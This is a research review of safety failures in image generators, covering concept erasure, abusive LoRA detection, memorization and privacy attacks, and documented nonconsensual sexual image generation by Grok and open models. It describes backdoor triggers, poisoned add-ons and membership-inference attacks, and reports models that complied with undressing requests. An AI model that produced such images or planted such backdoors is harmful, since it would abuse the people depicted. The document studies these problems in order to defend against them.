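Robust erasure methods often make a model worse at generating neighbouring concepts. In tests by Lu and colleagues, STEREO, which also searches for inputs that still produce the erased concept and trains against them, reached 52.8% accuracy on unrelated concepts, compared with 75.0% for UCE. A developer who erases a weapon may accept some loss of detail in pictures of tools, but an artist may object if erasing a similar style makes the model worse at producing theirs.

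These drawbacks have been hard to compare because test conditions differed. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common benchmark with twelve methods and nine measures, including robustness to attack and image quality. Its comparison of methods for erasing nudity revealed large trade-offs that the separate tests had hidden. But the benchmark uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it provides little evidence of how the methods perform on current models.

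### Can erasure secure an open-weight model?

Users of an open-weight model control its weights and can easily teach it an erased concept again, so erasure arguably only delays someone who wants the concept.

The argument does not apply to hosted services, where erasure makes more sense. Civitai uses a form of erasure in its online generator to prevent illegal images of children, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026). However, a service that lets customers add LoRA files gives them back some control over the weights.

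The fine-tuning results support the claim that relearning a concept takes little training, at least for particular people, objects and styles. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their prompts produced the character before fine-tuning, but afterwards the model could draw it in new situations. Even if a concept were erased perfectly, the model could therefore learn it again from new examples.

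This also limits what filtering the training data can achieve. Filtering has one advantage over erasure, because a concept the model never learned cannot remain hidden in its weights. But in the study of child filtering described earlier, Creţu and colleagues found that filtering made direct misuse only somewhat harder, gave open-weight models no protection, and made the model worse at related subjects, such as playgrounds.

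Very broad filtering might hold up better. Creţu and colleagues note that when the makers of GLIDE removed all images of people from one model's training data, they could not get it to draw people. Teaching a model the human form would probably take more work than adding one character, but few users would want a general-purpose generator that can't draw people.

Defenders of erasure can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Many people use a model as it comes, and some who would type a forbidden prompt wouldn't bother to fine-tune. Developers can also try to make unwanted fine-tuning harder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes IMMA, which is meant to do this by altering the weights in advance. Creţu and colleagues suggest as a target for such defences that adapting the model should take about as much effort as training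 one from scratch.

The reply is reasonable for casual misuse if each user has to restore the concept themselves, but once one person has trained a LoRA that does this, everyone else only has to download it. If the developer published the original model before erasing the concept, users don't need the LoRA. How well erasure deters people therefore depends partly on whether sharing platforms can find and remove such files.

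### Checking a shared file without generating anything

Platforms usually test what a model can do by generating images with it. Generating child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even when the purpose is to check a file. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues therefore developed a way to test, without generating images, whether someone has specialised a LoRA for such material.

Their method, Gaussian probing, loads the LoRA into its base model and runs the denoiser on random noise without a prompt. It records the activity of chosen internal layers at each step but never decodes the result into an image. The file's signature is the average over $m$ noise samples $\nu_j$:

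$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar{H}(\Delta; \nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the LoRA's weight changes and $\bar{H}$ is the layers' activity averaged over the steps. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the signatures of harmful files from those of harmless ones.

A classifier could also examine the weights directly, but it might learn irrelevant clues. On Civitai, for example, LoRAs for adult content tend to be larger than others, with a median rank of 64 compared with 32. When the researchers rescaled the weights of legal test files to hide differences in magnitude, the AUC of a weight-based classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

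For the main test, organisations with legal authority held the illegal-content LoRAs, and the researchers handled no abuse images. The method identified all 18 such files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and all 74 for Flux. These samples are small, and a method that misses 15% of files would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty.

False alarms were much rarer than with the backdoor detector described earlier. The method wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary files for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for Flux. At the rate Civitai's users train LoRAs, a 1% error rate would still produce about 8,700 false alarms a month. Reviewers could not resolve these cases by generating pictures. Some of the flagged adult-content files may have been correct detections, because nobody knew for certain what their makers had trained them on.

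The method detects LoRAs trained directly on illegal images. It does not determine whether a model can produce such images, and the researchers did not design it to catch harmful combinations of separate files or merged models. They also leave open whether a similar test could work on a complete pre-trained model. Rescaling was the only disguise they tested, and they ask anyone who finds another to report it privately so that platforms can respond before it becomes public.

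## Which failures are particular to diffusion

Developers could avoid most of these failures by switching to another kind of generator if diffusion itself causes them, but switching would change little if the causes are web data or open release. Diffusion looks worse than the two main alternatives, adversarial networks and autoregressive models, in some comparisons and better in others.

### How the alternatives work

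A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into a picture in a single pass, and the discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. It never receives a training image and learns about the data only through the discriminator's feedback. A denoiser trains on the images themselves, so one might expect it to memorize more.

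An autoregressive image model builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. An encoder first turns each training image into a sequence of tokens, usually entries in a fixed list of visual patterns. The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The probability of a whole image is the product of these predictions:

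$$p(x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

If a three-token image gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its overall probability is 0.09. Training raises this number for the training images.

### What the makers of current systems disclose

The comparison matters now because leading products may be moving away from pure diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, but the generator may still use diffusion for part of the work. A sample image on OpenAI's launch page shows a whiteboard diagram of a transformer, a network built from attention layers, feeding a diffusion stage that produces the pixels. A combination of the two methods was also the best guess in a post in the newsletter Interconnects. Neither source is firm evidence of how the product works.

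OpenAI has since disclosed less. It declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2, states only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Flash and refers readers to that model's card. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API* describes the smaller Nano Banana 2 Lite as a multimodal transformer. This doesn't show whether the model uses diffusion, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion model built from a transformer. Researchers who want to compare architectures therefore have to use models whose makers have published the design.

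### Diffusion models copy more than GANs

Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10 and counted the training images that reappeared as near-copies. The best diffusion model reproduced 301 and the best GAN 150, although both had an FID score of 2.9. This comparison is the basis for the claim that diffusion models leak twice as much training data as GANs. *MGE* (2026) repeats a similar claim, that diffusion models are more vulnerable to privacy attacks than other generators.

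Comparing models of equal quality matters because better models tended to copy more, among both GANs and diffusion models. The four weaker GANs reproduced between 49 and 95 images. But only one pair of models had equal quality, and the other diffusion model, with an FID of 3.2, reproduced 232. The finding that diffusion models copy more is therefore more reliable than the factor of two.

Membership inference gave a similar result. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 50% of the diffusion models' training images and less than 30% of the GANs', even though the attack on the GANs had access to the discriminator, which a developer doesn't need to release.

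GANs and diffusion models also memorized many of the same images. A GAN trained on half the dataset memorized 361 images, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that a diffusion model had memorized. The overlap expected by chance is about 10. Some images are evidently at risk of being memorized by either type of model.

### Large autoregressive models leak more than diffusion models

*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 autoregressive models with eight diffusion models, all trained on ImageNet to generate images from a class label instead of a prompt. The researchers used the strongest attack they had for each family, then repeated the test with a simple attack that uses only each model's ordinary training loss. The table shows the share of training images found at a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find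 1%.

| Model | Family | Strongest attack | Simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | 94.57% | 4.95% |
| RAR-XXL | Autoregressive | 49.80% | 5.73% |
| VAR-d16 | Autoregressive | 3.05% | 1.50% |
| MAR-H | Autoregressive, with a diffusion part | 3.40% | 1.61% |
| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 6.38% | 0.95% |

SiT-XL/2 had the highest rate of any diffusion model under the strongest attack. Tests on sets of images needed as few as four images to show that VAR-d30 had trained on them, but at least 200 for the diffusion models.

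With the simple attack, the large autoregressive models still leaked, while the results for diffusion models were no better than guessing. However, the gap was much smaller, and the same attack isn't an equally hard test for both families, because it picks a random noise level for a diffusion model and some levels reveal far more than others.

Size explains part of the difference. VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest diffusion model tested. VAR-d16 has only 310 million, and the strongest attack found fewer of its training images than it did for SiT-XL/2, which has 675 million. Among the autoregressive models, the correlation between size and the attack's success was 0.93. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match the models for size or training time, and instead chose models that their makers had trained to perform as well as possible.

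They also argue that the design of autoregressive models makes them leak more about their training images. An autoregressive model outputs a probability for every token, while a denoiser outputs only predicted noise. The autoregressive model also learns from many predictions at once for each training image, and an attacker can add up the evidence from all of them. Suppose training on an image raises each token's score by a tenth of its normal variation. That shift is almost invisible in one token, but over 256 independent tokens it grows to 1.6 times the normal variation of the total. Real tokens are not fully independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

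The researchers also recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30. This number is not comparable with the 109 near-copies from Stable Diffusion, because the researchers used complete training images to choose promising candidates, then gave the model the opening tokens of each one to finish. Under Nasr and colleagues' definitions, this is closer to reconstruction than to extraction. It is still evidence of memorization, because the method never reproduced an image from outside the training set.

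These results come from models trained on about a million images. The researchers could not properly test larger autoregressive generators because their makers don't fully disclose the training data. They did test a version of VAR-d16 trained with captions, and the attack found 6.11% of its training images, twice the rate for the version trained with class labels. Captions may therefore increase leakage in autoregressive models too.

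### Fewer unsafe images, partly because more images fail

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models that can generate images. With all external safeguards switched off, each model generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts chosen to produce unsafe content. An automatic classifier from OpenAI then labelled the 82,880 images as safe or unsafe.

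The diffusion models generally produced fewer unsafe images than the language models. On a set of 30 long, detailed prompts, the classifier flagged 28% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20% from Turbo. The rates for the language models ranged from 30% for TokenFlow to 61% for Janus Pro.

However, the diffusion models often failed to draw anything meaningful. On 50 prompts with complicated wording, 80% of the images from Large and 66% from Turbo were damaged, for example by black patches or illegible text. The highest rate for a language model was 4.5%. The classifier labelled almost all the damaged images as safe, which lowers the measured rate of unsafe images. For example, if 80 out of 100 images are damaged and half of the remaining 20 are unsafe, the measured rate is only 10%. Replacing the offensive words with harmless ones hardly changed the rate of damage, so they were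 not the main cause. Both diffusion models also scored zero on Chinese translations of the 30 long prompts, because they could not follow the translations.

The ranking also depends on the classifier. With a second classifier, which agreed with human reviewers less often, the rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on the long prompts was 38%. That was higher than the 31% for Janus, one of the language models, and close to the 40% for TokenFlow.

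The comparison also does not cleanly separate diffusion from autoregression. *COOPER* (2025) reports that Bagel, one of the five language models, generates images with rectified flow, the same kind of method that Stable Diffusion 3 uses. Yet Bagel damaged only 4.5% of its images, which suggests that the difference depends more on how well a model interprets the prompt than on how it generates the image.

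Safeguards made a larger difference than architecture in a further test of two diffusion models. On the long prompts, 35% of images from the open-weight FLUX.1-schnell were unsafe, compared with 1% of those from DALL·E 2. Leng and colleagues attribute DALL·E 2's low rate largely to the filters in OpenAI's hosted service, which reject many such requests.

### Why detectors miss more of the newer fakes

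Leng and colleagues also tested whether existing detectors could recognise generated images as fake. They gave each of the seven models 2,000 ordinary captions and ran four detectors on the resulting 14,000 images. Images from the language models were generally harder to detect than those from the diffusion models. On one set of captions, one detector caught more than 81% of the images from each diffusion model but only 60% from VILA-U and 48% from Janus.

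The gap came mostly from the detectors' training data. A detector trained from scratch on images from all seven models was more than 90% accurate on each. A detector trained only on fakes from Janus did almost perfectly on Janus and poorly on the others. A company that relies on a detector therefore has to keep retraining it as new generators appear, whatever their architecture.

Part of the gap returned when the researchers added detail to the captions. The retrained detector's accuracy fell from 93% to 80% for TokenFlow and from 98% to 88% for VILA-U, but stayed near 100% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The researchers conclude that language models use the extra detail to make more realistic images. The detector was trained on images from short captions, so also training it on images from longer ones might recover some of the lost accuracy.

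### Sorting the failures by cause

One way to sort the failures is to imagine replacing the denoiser with another kind of generator while keeping the training data and form of release the same. A failure that would disappear depends on diffusion. If it would remain, the next question is whether it would disappear if the developer kept the weights private.

| Main cause | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
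| Diffusion | Membership tests based on denoising error | They need a model that restores images at known noise levels |
| Diffusion | Triggers in the starting noise | The attacker changes the noising process used in training |
| Diffusion | Logos planted in cached, partly denoised images | The remaining denoising steps refine the logo |
| Shared data and training methods | Skewed portrayals and poisoned concepts | Any generator can learn them from the same pictures and captions |
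| Shared data and training methods | Copied training images | GANs and autoregressive models also memorize |
| Shared data and training methods | Over-optimised rewards | Developers use similar rewards to tune other generators |
| Open release | Disabled filters and restored concepts | The user controls the software and the weights |
| Open release | Backdoors in shared add-ons | Users load files from strangers |

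*Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Grossklags and colleagues, 2023) explains that diffusion gives attackers unusual opportunities because its noising process follows a fixed, public formula. An attacker can therefore add noise to a candidate picture exactly as training would have. With other generators, the attacker usually has to search for an input that approximately reproduces the picture, which loses information.

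Noise triggers are less clearly particular to diffusion, because a GAN also starts from random noise and an attacker might be able to plant a trigger in it. But BadDiffusion mixes its trigger into the images at every noise level, and GANs don't have noise levels.

Both diffusion and autoregressive models produce skewed portrayals of people. In OpenAI's tests with prompts such as "a doctor", 86% of the people in DALL·E 3's images were male and 90% were white. For GPT-4o's autoregressive generator, the figures were 79% and 67%. The newer model was less skewed, but in the same direction. The tests do not show whether the improvement came from the architecture, the data or later tuning.

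The training objective favors copying in autoregressive models as well as in diffusion models. Once the opening tokens match only one training image, an autoregressive model with the lowest possible training loss gives all the probability to that image's next token. It would therefore reproduce the training set, just as the ideal denoiser does. Both kinds of model can also produce extra limbs. Smoothing of the score is a cause particular to diffusion, but the autoregressive model Janus-Pro also drew duplicated limbs after reward tuning.

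Failures that come from open release don't depend on the architecture. Leng and colleagues could switch off the safeguards around the language models as well as those around Stable Diffusion. LoRA files modify weight matrices, which autoregressive networks also have.

MAR belongs to both families. Its main network predicts groups of tokens from those already present, and a small diffusion network then generates their values. Kowalczuk and colleagues found weaknesses in both parts. Testing the diffusion part at one well-chosen noise level raised the attack's success on MAR-H from 2.88% to 3.30%, and they recovered five training images by giving the model part of an image to complete. MAR leaked far less than the largest VAR and RAR models. The researchers attribute this to its diffusion part, though MAR also differs from those models in other ways. If GPT-4o's generator is also a hybrid, an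 auditor would need to test it for the weaknesses of both families.

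## Which failure modes most need research

We cannot judge how much a failure matters from its cause. Backdoor triggers hidden in the starting noise are among the failures most specific to diffusion models, but investigators have documented few backdoored image models in real use. The best-documented harm happens much more simply, when someone asks for a sexual image of a real person and the system generates it.

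### Six criteria

Any ranking depends on what it counts. This one uses six criteria:

- Present harm is the damage that investigators have already documented.
- Future harm is the damage to expect if many more people use the technology.
- Reach is the number of people who can cause the failure. Anyone can type a request, but few people can plant a durable backdoor.
- Permanence is how hard the failure is to undo. An operator can repair a hosted service within days, but no developer can recall a downloaded model.
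- Neglect is how little work the problem receives for its size.
- Tractability is the chance that research, as opposed to a law or a company's decision, would change the outcome.

Present harm favours failures that are easy to see, so a low score may partly reflect poor detection.

### Grok's edits of real people

In late December 2025, the social network X launched one-click image editing with Grok, a chatbot from its affiliate xAI. Users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

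AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and that 81% of these people were women. An AI model labelled the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions. About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A manual search of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

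These figures do not measure consent, since some people may have asked for edits of their own pictures. But 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok were to someone else's post, though that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed about 65% of a separate sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The group estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in those 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children (Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*). The two samples used different definitions, so the rise from 53% to 65% does not show that the problem grew.

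AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) stresses that simple, direct requests worked, so users did not have to defeat any safeguard. It also reports that the share of images showing minimal attire fell below 10% by 13–14 January, after X introduced restrictions. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* likewise concludes that even basic safeguards can reduce abuse. The size of the safeguards' effect is uncertain because X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, which changed who was making requests.

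The restrictions on X did not extend to Grok's own app or website, as The New York Times (2026) reported. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described material still online.

### Open models and the files built on them

X could change Grok for everyone at once, but open models have no single operator. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Hugging Face Spaces, free web pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. In June 2026, they asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied. One request per model is too few to estimate failure rates, but the results show that nothing stopped the most obvious misuse of those seven models.

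A language model reviewed the source code of popular Spaces and found that only 3% checked generated images and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

The researchers published their own editing Spaces to learn what visitors ask for. The Spaces logged each request and returned an error instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests. About 790 were sexual, and about 655 of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. About 53 targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

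The 73% share of sexual requests is doubtful as a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised the Spaces as adult tools. They recorded nothing about who made the requests, so a few people rewording failed ones could account for many of the entries. People with ordinary editing tasks may also prefer other services. The experiment is good evidence that the demand exists, but weaker evidence of its share of all use.

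The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK body with legal permission to assess child sexual abuse material, found more AI-generated images of abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026)). It found 6,310, compared with just over 4,500 in 2025 (Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026)), so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Analysts found and assessed these images, so the count also depends on where they looked and what the public reported. It excludes videos and anything offenders keep offline.

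The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as the "tool of choice" for offenders and attributes much of the growth to LoRA files. The files are small and run offline, so people can keep sharing them privately after a platform deletes them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, an average of about 430 times each. These counts show how widely a single file can spread, though they don't prove that anyone used the files to make abusive images.

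### How much of this harm involves diffusion

The variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* modify Stable Diffusion and Flux, so they are certainly diffusion models. The other cases are less clear:

- xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora, the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024, as autoregressive. The company disclosed nothing about the technology behind the later Grok Imagine 1.0, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The January edits may therefore have involved no diffusion at all.
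- Bouchaud and Semenzin do not name the nine editing models, so their architecture is not established.
- The Internet Watch Foundation names Stable Diffusion as a popular generator but does not sort its 6,310 images by the type of model that made them.

A safeguard that works only by changing the denoising process could miss much of this harm. Checks on requests, generated images and shared files could help with any model architecture.

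### What surveys of the field count as gaps

Wei and colleagues end their survey with a list of weaknesses in the research. Many attacks assume white-box access and perform poorly against commercial models whose weights are secret. Most attacks and defences are based on experimental observations, with little theory to explain them. Defences tend to appear only after the attacks they address. Differential privacy, watermarks and filters all reduce image quality, add computing time or make models less convenient to use, and researchers have not measured these drawbacks well enough to weigh them against the benefits. The field also lacks common benchmarks, especially for fairness and copyright.

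*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) adds that most defences target one failure at a time, which makes it hard to compare risks across subjects, models and interfaces.

These criticisms are fair, although white-box access is a realistic assumption for open-weight models.

The survey's coverage also differs from the documented harms. Wei and colleagues compare their work with three earlier surveys across ten threats: extraction, reconstruction, membership inference, adversarial attacks, backdoors, jailbreaks, bias, model theft, prompt theft and hallucination. Only adversarial attacks appear in all four surveys. The list does not include sexual depictions of real people made without their consent, or the sharing of files made to produce them.

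Jailbreaks are the closest category, but Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an altered input that evades a safety check. Neither Grok's users nor the testers on Hugging Face needed to alter their inputs in this way. The survey mentions offensive uses of generated pictures and recommends that developers define potential harms in advance. Still, a researcher who chose a topic from its ten categories could easily miss the failures that have affected the most people.

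### Safeguards that survive in open-weight models

The case for this research is that people cause serious harm with open models, existing safeguards are too easy to remove, and research could make them last.

The Internet Watch Foundation's findings and the count of deepfake variants support the claim about harm. The evidence that safeguards can be removed is also strong, since filters are optional and light fine-tuning can restore an erased concept, sometimes by accident. But nobody has shown that a safeguard can withstand a determined user who controls the weights.

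Another serious objection would apply even to a perfect method. Offenders can keep using capable models that are already in circulation without lasting safeguards. A new method would protect only future models, and only if nearly every developer of a good open model adopted it.

The objection limits the benefit but does not remove it. The Internet Watch Foundation expects offenders to gain as open models catch up with commercial ones, so keeping them on older models would have some value. A method would only need to be too expensive for all but a few people to undo, though current methods fall far short of this.

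### Checks on shared add-ons

A platform that could tell what a LoRA does before publishing it could block both LoRAs specialised for harmful uses and those with hidden backdoors. This would matter only if a large share of the harm comes from LoRAs shared on platforms, the platforms are failing to catch them, and better tests are possible.

All three conditions hold to a reasonable degree. Most of the deepfake variants were on public repositories, where anyone could count them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly found that AI-generated sexual videos come disproportionately from a few models, whose variants are distributed by a few platforms. The PoisonLoRA tests showed that two platforms did not catch files with hidden behaviour. Suriyakumar and colleagues' probing method identified LoRAs trained on illegal images without generating any such images.

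Other approaches are less mature. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing nonconsensual intimate images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several ways to inspect a fine-tuned diffusion model without generating images, but leaves the experiments to future work.

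The main objection is that removed files reappear elsewhere. Civitai promised to remove every deepfake of an identifiable person, which would cover all 35,000 variants in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If both counts cover the same files, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face alone. Others may have moved to places nobody has counted.

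This is a reason for several platforms to use the same test. An exact fingerprint would catch unchanged copies, and research could help platforms recognise files that someone has merged or rescaled. No test will detect files that offenders exchange privately. But many casual users rely on public search pages, and making the files harder to find there would probably reduce the number of casual users.

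### Privacy guarantees at scale

Differential privacy is the only defence for training images that comes with a guarantee, but it can make training fail. Hospitals and companies that want to share models trained on private images therefore need better methods.

It is less clear whether this need is urgent. The near-copies researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion were of pictures already on the public web, and membership tests on large pre-trained models do little better than chance. Someone could reasonably object that privacy has already received more attention than the documented harm justifies.

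The objection is weaker for small fine-tuned models, which leak more and may contain more sensitive pictures. A leak is also permanent, because nobody can make a medical scan private again. Wei and colleagues suggest asking whether there is a provable minimum that any diffusion model must reveal about its training data. Even a discouraging answer would be useful, because if good image quality always required a serious leak, hospitals would know not to publish models trained on patients' scans.

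### Tests that predict failures in deployment

Developers use safety tests to decide whether a product is ready, but OpenAI and an outside company got opposite results when they compared the same two models. Better tests would help if developers and regulators acted on them.

One improvement is calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a test gives each of 1,000 requests a 4% chance of producing a forbidden picture, about 40 should produce one. Suppose a developer blocks any subject with an estimated risk above 5%. A subject estimated at 4% but with a true risk of 8% would pass, and a million requests for it would produce about 80,000 forbidden pictures instead of the expected 40,000. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* criticises current evaluations for relying on informal audits and overall success rates,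 which can hide such errors.

Grok is the strongest counterexample to the value of this work. A tester could have found the problem with one ordinary request, so addressing it required a decision to act rather than a more accurate test. The same applies to the seven models on Hugging Face.

Tests become more valuable once someone has a duty to act on the results. The European Parliament has approved a ban that covers AI systems lacking reasonable safeguards against making intimate images of people without their consent. To enforce such a rule, regulators need a way to test whether a safeguard is reasonable, including against people who repeatedly try to get around it.

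### A theory of memorization

The copying times measured on small face datasets do not apply to web-scale generators. With a theory that included captions, duplicates and fine-tuning, a developer could predict which images a model would copy before paying to train it.

However, developers can already reduce copying by removing duplicate training images, and it is unclear how much more they would do if they had a forecast. Researchers are also already studying the subject, and published more than a dozen papers on memorization in diffusion models in 2026 alone.

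The best reason to develop this theory is that other work depends on it. Courts are considering whether a model contains copies of its training images, and engineers who design privacy-preserving training methods need to know what a model has to store. These benefits are indirect, however, and the theory would not affect the worst documented harms.

### The ranking

The table scores each candidate from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on the six criteria. The scores are judgements about the harm that each line of research could address.

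| Candidate | Present harm | Future harm | Reach | Permanence | Neglect | Tractability | Total | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on shared add-ons | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 | Early methods work and platforms could use them soon |
| Safeguards in open-weight models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 | The harm is severe, but no method withstands retraining |
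| Tests that predict failures | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13 | Every new product needs them, but someone must act on the results |
| Privacy guarantees | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | Leaks are permanent, but few people have suffered one |
| Theory of memorization | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | The field is active and the benefits are indirect |

Checks on add-ons score lower on present harm than safeguards in the models because some base models, such as the seven on Hugging Face, can produce abusive images without an add-on. Lasting safeguards score low on neglect because researchers have published many erasure methods, though few withstand deliberate retraining.

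The leading candidate is only one point ahead, so a single changed score could produce a tie. The order also depends on the weights. The next table shows the totals when one criterion counts as much as the other five together. For example, when present harm gets the extra weight, add-on checks total 5 × 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 23.

| Candidate | Equal weights | Present harm first | Future harm first | Neglect first |
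|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on shared add-ons | 15 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Safeguards in open-weight models | 14 | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| Tests that predict failures | 13 | 21 | 25 | 21 |
| Privacy guarantees | 10 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Theory of memorization | 9 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Someone who cares most about present or future harm should put lasting safeguards first. If future harm matters most, better tests also move above add-on checks, because the tests apply to products that don't exist yet. A funder looking for neglected work should choose add-on checks by a wide margin and rank lasting safeguards no higher than privacy guarantees.

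Add-on checks never rank below third, so they are the safest choice for someone unsure how to weight the criteria. Lasting safeguards are a riskier choice because the problem is harder, but success would bring a larger benefit. The theory of memorization ranks last in every column, but someone who thinks private training cannot succeed without it could reasonably rank it higher.

### What depends on law and platform policy

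Some of the worst failures persist even though the technical remedy already exists. The few Hugging Face Spaces that check their pictures typically use a free classifier released with Stable Diffusion. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* notes that Gemini and ChatGPT have safeguards meant to block requests to undress people. Hugging Face could require similar checks on its Spaces without waiting for new research. A letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress asks the company what review it applied before such tools became public.

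Research also cannot settle the question of who is responsible. AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's separate website and apps, so the company could offer in one place what it restricted in another. When Bouchaud and Semenzin published their report in July, the European Parliament's ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the EU Council had not yet formally adopted it.

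The UK now bans adapting a model to produce child sexual abuse material or distributing such a model, according to the Free Press Journal. The United States had no federal law aimed explicitly at such models as of a March 2026 review by the Internet Watch Foundation. A detector can find a harmful file in any country, but the response depends on local law.

Enforcement against individuals may also help. The Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in its data from X, and it identified full or partial locations for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some offenders avoid hosted services because they fear being traced. That fear deters abuse on those services but pushes people towards open models, where the technical problem is hardest.

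The law can also make research easier. Most researchers are not allowed to generate illegal images to test a safeguard, but the UK government has moved to let authorised bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test AI models. Without such permission, developers and independent researchers have to rely on indirect methods for the category of harm where mistakes matter most.
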